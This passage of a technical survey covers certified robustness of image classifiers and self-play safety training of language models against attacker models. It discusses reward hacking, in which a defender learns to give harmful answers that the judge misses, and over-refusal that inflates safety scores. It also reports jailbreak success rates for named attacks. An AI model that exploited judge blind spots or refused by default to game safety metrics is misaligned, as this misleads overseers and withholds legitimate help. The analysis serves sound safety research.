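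For larger images, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz network to between one and two billion parameters. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. Training uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant L then depends on rounding throughout the process.

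*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The smoothing formula can't certify a radius of 2.0 at that noise level, since even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 0.95. The method must therefore use a different certificate, and its figures aren't directly comparable with those from ordinary smoothing.

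### Exploitability from a fresh best reply

When the defender's opponent is another trained program, as in simulated network security, the defender can measure exploitability by keeping its strategy fixed and training a new attacker to exploit it. The attacker's measured regret is the loss the new attacker causes minus the loss the current attacker causes. The defender's worst-case loss equals its current loss plus the attacker's true regret, so the guarantee depends on the attacker's side of the test.

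Lanier and colleagues build this test into training with a method called policy-space response oracles. It repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the payoff of every pairing of the current attackers and defenders.
2. Solve the resulting table for an equilibrium.
3. Train one new attacker against the defender's mixture and one new defender against the attacker's mixture, and add both to the table.

The loop stops when neither new strategy does better than the existing mixture. But each new strategy comes from a training run of limited length, so it may fail because it was poorly trained rather than because there was nothing to exploit.

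In the three-by-three table with the underestimated attack A3, the defender's mixture loses 0.5 to the current attacker and 0.9 to A3, so the attacker's true regret is 0.4. If a briefly trained new attacker causes a loss of 0.55, the measured regret is only 0.05. Measured regret is a lower bound, as is the result of an attack on an image classifier. It is too low by the difference between the loss the best reply would cause and the loss the new attacker causes, which here is 0.35.

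Noise can make the estimate too high, because the new attack that scores best among many is likely to be one whose test runs overstated the loss it causes. Testing that attack again on fresh runs removes this bias.

A defender can look for weak replies by training several attackers from different starting points and plotting the loss they cause against training time. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the exploitability is higher than the measured value. A flat curve suggests that the measured value is accurate, but less conclusively, because every run may have got stuck in the same way.

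### What a table of known attacks leaves out

Rathbun and colleagues built their mixture of CIFAR-10 defences with a method they called Game theoretic Mixed Experts, or GaME. The mixture's minimum accuracy of 63% comes from a linear programme with one constraint for each listed attack. The programme has no constraint for an unlisted attack, so the mixture's accuracy under such an attack could be as low as 0%.

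A new attack can be much stronger than older ones with the same budget and the same kind of alteration. Rathbun and colleagues studied a defence called Trash is Treasure, which alters each image by attacking one network and then classifies it with another. Two older attacks left the defence with at least 52% accuracy. They then designed an attack that averages gradients over the defence's random choices, and it cut accuracy to 8.6%. All three attacks had the same per-pixel budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. A table built with only the older attacks would have given this defence a minimum accuracy of 52%, and the solution could have relied heavily on the defence.

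The same thing happened when they added detectors, which flag an image as suspicious when the networks disagree about its label. Their existing attack was poorly suited to such detectors, so they designed a version that aims for a wrong label with the most votes. This raised the attack's success rate by 50% on CIFAR-10 and by 85.3% on Tiny ImageNet. With detectors, their mixture kept 82.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every attack in the study, but that figure also depends on the list of attacks being complete.

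A guarantee against every alteration within the budget needs a certificate for the networks themselves. The optimistic certificate for estimated games covers only strategies already in the table, and measuring the listed pairings more accurately doesn't change that. A defender can add attacks by training new best replies to the mixture, but the longer list still doesn't cover every possible alteration.

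### Measuring sensitivity directly

To measure how much each source of error matters for a finished model, a defender can change one part of the test at a time and plot the worst-case loss found.

| What to vary | What to hold fixed | What the curve measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strength: number of steps and restarts | Budget and attack loss | How much a weak search misses | Loss still rising at the strongest setting |
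| Budget: from 0 to 128/255 per pixel | Attack loss and strength | How fast the loss grows beyond the training budget | A steep rise just beyond the training budget |
| Attack loss: cross-entropy, score difference | Budget, steps and number of searches | How many errors one attack loss misses | A large gap between the curves |

Every test should use the same images, so differences between curves don't come from the sample. When testing attack strength, the defender should also keep the most damaging alteration found so far for each image, so the curve can't fall as the attack gets stronger.

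The largest budget, 128/255, gives an exact check on the search because an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. If the measured accuracy at this budget is above 10%, the search has missed some errors.

In tests by Bai and colleagues, changing the attack loss alone moved the measured accuracy by more than 33 points.

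If a certificate is available, the defender can add its upper limit to the budget plot, which then shows the range between the error the attack finds and the certified limit at each budget. If the strength curve is flat and far below that limit, the search may be stuck or the certificate may be loose. A gradient-free search can help distinguish the two, because any extra errors it finds are ones the gradient search missed.

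Changing one setting at a time can still mislead if the right value of one setting depends on another. Suppose a search starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 1/255. It can reach every part of the attack set at a budget of 8/255, but at 16/255 it can't change any pixel by more than 10/255. The loss curve would level off because the search can't go any further, not because the model is robust. The defender should increase the step size in proportion to the budget and repeat the strength test at the largest budgets that matter.

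## Do the guarantees carry over to language models trained against an attacker model?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get an answer by rewording the request, which is called a jailbreak. Several research groups now train a language model against an attacker that is also a language model, and two of them prove that at equilibrium the defending model responds safely to every prompt. But these proofs count a response as safe if a judge model scores it as safe, and the trained models are still far from equilibrium.

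For language models, no budget limits the attacker. The attack set contains every prompt that anyone can write, so the defender can't set it too small. The defender still has to estimate which prompt is worst and how much harm it causes.

### The game in Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a game in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has four steps.

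1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request from a dataset and rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes benign ones look suspicious.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds to it.
3. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
4. These labels determine both players' rewards, and training adjusts the shared model so that each role earns more.

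The reward is a loss with its sign reversed, so the defender maximises it and the attacker minimises it. Training includes benign requests because a defender trained only on harmful ones could maximise its reward by refusing everything.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers an idealised version of this game with rewards from −1 to 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A plain refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0. Let V be the average reward at equilibrium.

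1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. No switch helps at equilibrium, so V ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending the same prompt every time. This doesn't help either, so the average reward on that prompt is at least V.
3. Step 2 applies to any prompt, so no prompt has an average reward below 0.

If the defender always gives the same response to a prompt, that response can't be unsafe, because it would score −1.

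The argument also works for an approximate equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies, then V ≥ −0.05 and the average reward on every prompt is at least −0.10.

Language models usually choose their responses partly at random, which weakens the guarantee. The share of unsafe responses to a prompt can be as high as (1 − V)/2. For example, if safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones score −1, a prompt with an average score of 0 gets an unsafe response half of the time. At equilibrium, the defender gives no unsafe responses to the prompts that the attacker sends, since it would gain by dropping them. Unsafe responses can remain on the other prompts, which a real attacker is free to send.

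*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. It treats the game as sequential and requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any response the defender might give then has the highest score available for that prompt, so it scores at least as high as a refusal. If refusals never score below 0, none of the defender's possible responses do either.

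Their proof shows that a defender that always picks the highest-scoring response never picks one that scores below a refusal. This follows almost immediately from the definition and doesn't use the attacker's strategy. The attacker only determines which prompts the defender is trained on.

### The rewards used in training

The reward used in training differs from the idealised one. Self-RedTeam adds one amount if the response is harmless and subtracts it if the response is harmful. It then adds a second amount if the defender was right to refuse or to answer, and subtracts it otherwise. MAGIC uses the same two parts, with amounts of 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for the choice to refuse or answer.

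| Request | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0.5 |
| Benign | Harmful | −0.5 |

The proofs still work with these numbers, because they require only that refusals never score below 0 and that harmful responses always score below 0. Both conditions hold whenever the second amount is smaller than the first.

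Self-RedTeam also rewards both players for following a set format and rewards the attacker for keeping the intent of the original request. These extra rewards make the game no longer zero-sum. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues therefore treat them as constraints on what each player may do, and say that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game. They also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

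Their constraint that the defender must not refuse benign requests undermines the proof, because step 1 compares the defender with one that refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every benign one, but telling the two apart without error is much harder than refusing everything. Dropping the constraint would be simpler, since refusing a benign request already lowers the defender's reward.

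### When the judge is wrong

The theorem bounds the judged reward, so judge errors weaken the guarantee on the true reward. If every judged reward is within τ of the true reward, and the judge scores refusals correctly, the true reward on every prompt is at least −τ. If the judge may also score refusals up to τ too low, the bound becomes −2τ, as in the general result for payoff errors.

A small τ would not matter in the idealised game. An unsafe response has a true reward of −1, so a guarantee of −0.05 for a single response still rules it out. But when a judge labels responses as harmful or harmless, its errors are large. If it labels a harmful response harmless, it gives a reward of at least 0 instead of the true −1, so τ is at least 1. The guarantee then falls to −1, the lowest possible reward.

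A judge that misses only 1% of harmful responses gives no worst-case guarantee, because τ is the maximum error, not the average. Training also makes the defender more likely to give one of the missed responses. Suppose the defender can respond to a prompt in three ways.

| Response | Judged reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious, partly helpful answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmful answer that the judge misses | 0.8 | −1 |

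At equilibrium the defender gives the harmful answer, because it has the highest judged reward. More training brings the defender closer to this choice.

The separate reward for refusals gives some protection against judge errors. In Self-RedTeam, if the judge recognises that the prompt is harmful but misses the harm in the response, the defender scores 0.5 using MAGIC's reward amounts, less than the 1.5 for refusing. The harmful answer becomes the best choice only if the judge also mistakes the prompt for a benign one. MAGIC uses the original request to decide whether a refusal was right, so a disguise that fools the judge about the prompt doesn't change this part of the reward. But MAGIC doesn't separately reward the attacker for keeping the original intent, so the attacker may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the defender then loses reward for answering it.

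The attacker in training won't expose these errors, because its reward comes from the same judge. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful response 20% of the time, and the judge catches every case. Another prompt always gets a harmful response, but the judge catches only 5% of these responses. The attacker in training learns to send the first prompt because it earns a reward 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the second. A real attacker would send the second, since it always gets a harmful response.

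Self-RedTeam even rewards the attacker for staying with prompts that the judge handles well. When the original request is harmful, the attacker gets a bonus if the judge still labels the rewritten prompt as harmful. The bonus keeps the attacker from switching to harmless topics, but it also discourages prompts whose harmful intent the judge fails to detect.

### A judge that compares two responses

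In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) try to make the judge harder to exploit. Their method, AdvGame, shows the judge two responses at once and asks which is better, because language models are better at comparing responses than at scoring them consistently. The attacker and defender are separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a single shared model can't be safe if the right instructions make it write harmful attacks.

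They also give the players goals that aren't exact opposites, so the game isn't zero-sum. The attacker's goal is to make the defender comply with harmful requests and avoid answering benign ones. If its goal were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which is unhelpful but harmless.

AdvGame has an equilibrium result but no safety theorem. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from its original model, and Paulus and colleagues show that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to

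(its probability in the original model) × exp(R/0.1)

where 0.1 is the weight on the penalty and R is a score that reflects how often the judge prefers the response. Suppose the original model gives a safe and an unsafe response to some prompt equally often. If the judge prefers the safe one in 60% of comparisons, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. The equilibrium raises these odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the defender gives the safe response 98.3% of the time. If the judge instead prefers the unsafe response in 60% of comparisons, the defender gives that one 98.3% of the time. A judge that compares responses therefore needs only to prefer the right one more often than not, but it has to do so on every prompt.

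Their argument for the equilibrium also lets the best defender's response depend on the original request, although the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful request and a benign one can be rewritten into the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the attacker starts from each. The same ambiguity arises with a road sign that an attacker might have repainted or reshaped.

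To test the effect of judging responses by comparison, Paulus and colleagues trained another model with a judge that scored one response at a time. This model's rewards looked better during training, but after training it gave harmful responses to 30.8% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, compared with 8.5% for the model trained on comparisons. They think this supports the view that models exploit single scores more easily, but they don't claim that it always happens.

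### How far training stopped from the equilibrium

If the judge were perfect and training reached the equilibrium, no attack would succeed. Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded against five models before and after training with Self-RedTeam. For the largest, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76% of requests before training and 66% after. That test used only 50 requests, so the difference is five requests and could be due to chance.

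During training, nearly 100% of the defender's responses to its own attacker were harmless. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training moves towards the safe equilibrium. But each of the five trained models still gave harmful responses to at least 21% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so the attacker used in training missed many prompts that work. The defender had learned to withstand its own attacker, just as image classifiers trained against a weak search learn to withstand the attacks that search finds.

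Other measurements also show the attacker's limits. Liu and colleagues classified about 250 of its attacks using a published list of 35 tactics. The attacks were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When the shared model was Llama 3.1, the attacker refused to write an attack 25% of the time because its safety training had carried over into the attacking role.

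Training also stops early and includes other goals. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, penalised changes from the original model, and in their main version also trained the model to imitate its own earlier responses to ordinary requests. The table shows how some of these choices affected the 14-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of comparisons in which another model rated the 14-billion-parameter model's responses above those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

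| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Suspicious-looking benign requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and imitation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and imitation (main version) | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

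Imitation restored the quality of ordinary responses but raised the attack success rate by 10 points. In the other versions, both players write out private reasoning before they act. A version without this reasoning had a lower attack success rate than the main version and almost the same quality, but the Llama model trained this way answered only 53% of the benign requests that looked suspicious.

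Self-play beat training on fixed attacks in this table, and AdvGame also benefited from an attacker that keeps learning. Freezing AdvGame's attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. Wen and colleagues found the opposite in MAGIC, where the attack success rate was 12.7% after training against a frozen attacker and 19.8% after training against a learning one. But the model trained against the frozen attacker also refused more harmless requests. In one test it answered 81% of them, while the other model answered 95%, so part of its lower attack success rate may come from refusing too much.

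### Whether other judges agree

If the safety gains came from exploiting WildGuard, they should shrink or disappear under other judges. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think the gains are real.

- They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard and 86.4% without this training.
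- Other judges scored the attacks that adapt to the model, and success rates fell there too.
- Four benchmarks come with their own labels, and Liu and colleagues say that Self-RedTeam improved on all of them.

The first two points are good evidence that the average improvement isn't limited to one judge. The third is weaker because a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused, even though the labels identify the harmful prompts. The claim also isn't quite right, because the Llama model's score on one of the four benchmarks fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

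The MAGIC and AdvGame papers report independent tests of the released 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training. The WildGuard figures are from Liu and colleagues, the Qwen3Guard figures from Wen and colleagues, and the GPT-4o figures from Paulus and colleagues.

| Disguised harmful requests from | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
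| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

Most of the improvement appears under all three judges. But on DAN, a gain of 17 points under WildGuard is close to zero under the other two. DAN is one of the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues cite as independent of any judge. The judge may not be the only cause of this difference, because the tests may also have used different settings and Liu and colleagues averaged over several training runs.

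Wen and colleagues ran two tests that allow a sharper comparison. Both used HarmBench's 320 harmful requests, which no attacker had rewritten. They scored the responses with Qwen3Guard, the judge used to train MAGIC, in one test and with GPT-4o in the other.

| Model | Harmful according to Qwen3Guard | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| The same, with Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
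| The same, with MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| The same, with Self-RedTeam | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| The same, with MAGIC | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Before training with MAGIC, the two judges flagged almost the same number of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses as harmful, 80 and 82. After training, Qwen3Guard flagged about 6 and GPT-4o flagged 43. If GPT-4o's labels were correct, Qwen3Guard missed at least 37 harmful responses.

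Wen and colleagues concluded that the two judges' yes-or-no verdicts were broadly consistent, but they compared them only on responses from the model before training. A judge's error rate may differ after training, because training favours the responses that the judge passes. Wen and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if it got the top score of 5, so a low threshold doesn't explain GPT-4o's higher count.

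Exploiting one particular judge can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears for Self-RedTeam, which trained with WildGuard. The two safety classifiers may share blind spots, or GPT-4o may be wrong about some responses. Part of the gap may also arise because the Qwen3Guard test cut each response to 512 tokens (word fragments) before scoring it.

### Attacks that adapt to the trained model

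Tests with fixed prompts understate what an attacker can do, because a real attacker can adapt the prompts to the model. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. therefore ran published adaptive attacks, using harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with the defence each group developed in the last column.

| Attack | Tested in | Without defence | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC or AdvGame |
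|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | MAGIC | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| PAIR | AdvGame | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | MAGIC | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| TAP | AdvGame | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | MAGIC | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| GCG | AdvGame | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | MAGIC | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

All three defences helped, but some attack succeeded at least a quarter of the time against each of them. MAGIC's own attacker, writing one prompt per request, succeeded only 9.0% of the time against MAGIC's defender in a separate test. Wen and colleagues observe that the contest between their two models levelled off during training, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. AutoDAN-Turbo's 54.7% success rate shows that a stronger attacker could still do much better, so the levelling off reflects the limits of the attacker used in training more than the strength of the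 defender.

AdvGame did much better against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts as its own attacker does. It did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which can produce unreadable text, a kind of attack that Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of training. The Llama model trained with AdvGame also became less useful, answering only 69.9% of the suspicious-looking benign requests, down from 98.8%.

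Models trained against an attacker model remain vulnerable to attacks that span several turns of conversation. Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming with ten strategies for each of 158 requests and counted an attack as successful if any strategy worked. It succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original 7-billion-parameter model, 89.9% after training with Self-RedTeam and 85.4% after training with MAGIC.

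Unlike the rates for image classifiers, these rates aren't strict lower bounds, because a judge again has to decide whether a response is harmful. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o was the judge and also guided most of the attacks, so an attack could end with a harmless response that GPT-4o wrongly scored as harmful. People would need to read the responses that GPT-4o scored as harmful to find out how often this happened.

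Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender with zero-sum rewards, much as Self-RedTeam does, and reports success rates of 3% or less for six attacks on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. But PAIR succeeded 80.4% of the time against the undefended model, compared with about 45% in the tests of MAGIC and AdvGame and 30.5% in the test by Liu and colleagues. The attacks, requests or judges must have differed considerably.

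Wang and colleagues also base their reward only on responses to harmful requests, and a refusal gets the maximum. A model that refused every prompt would therefore have a perfect worst-case score in that game.
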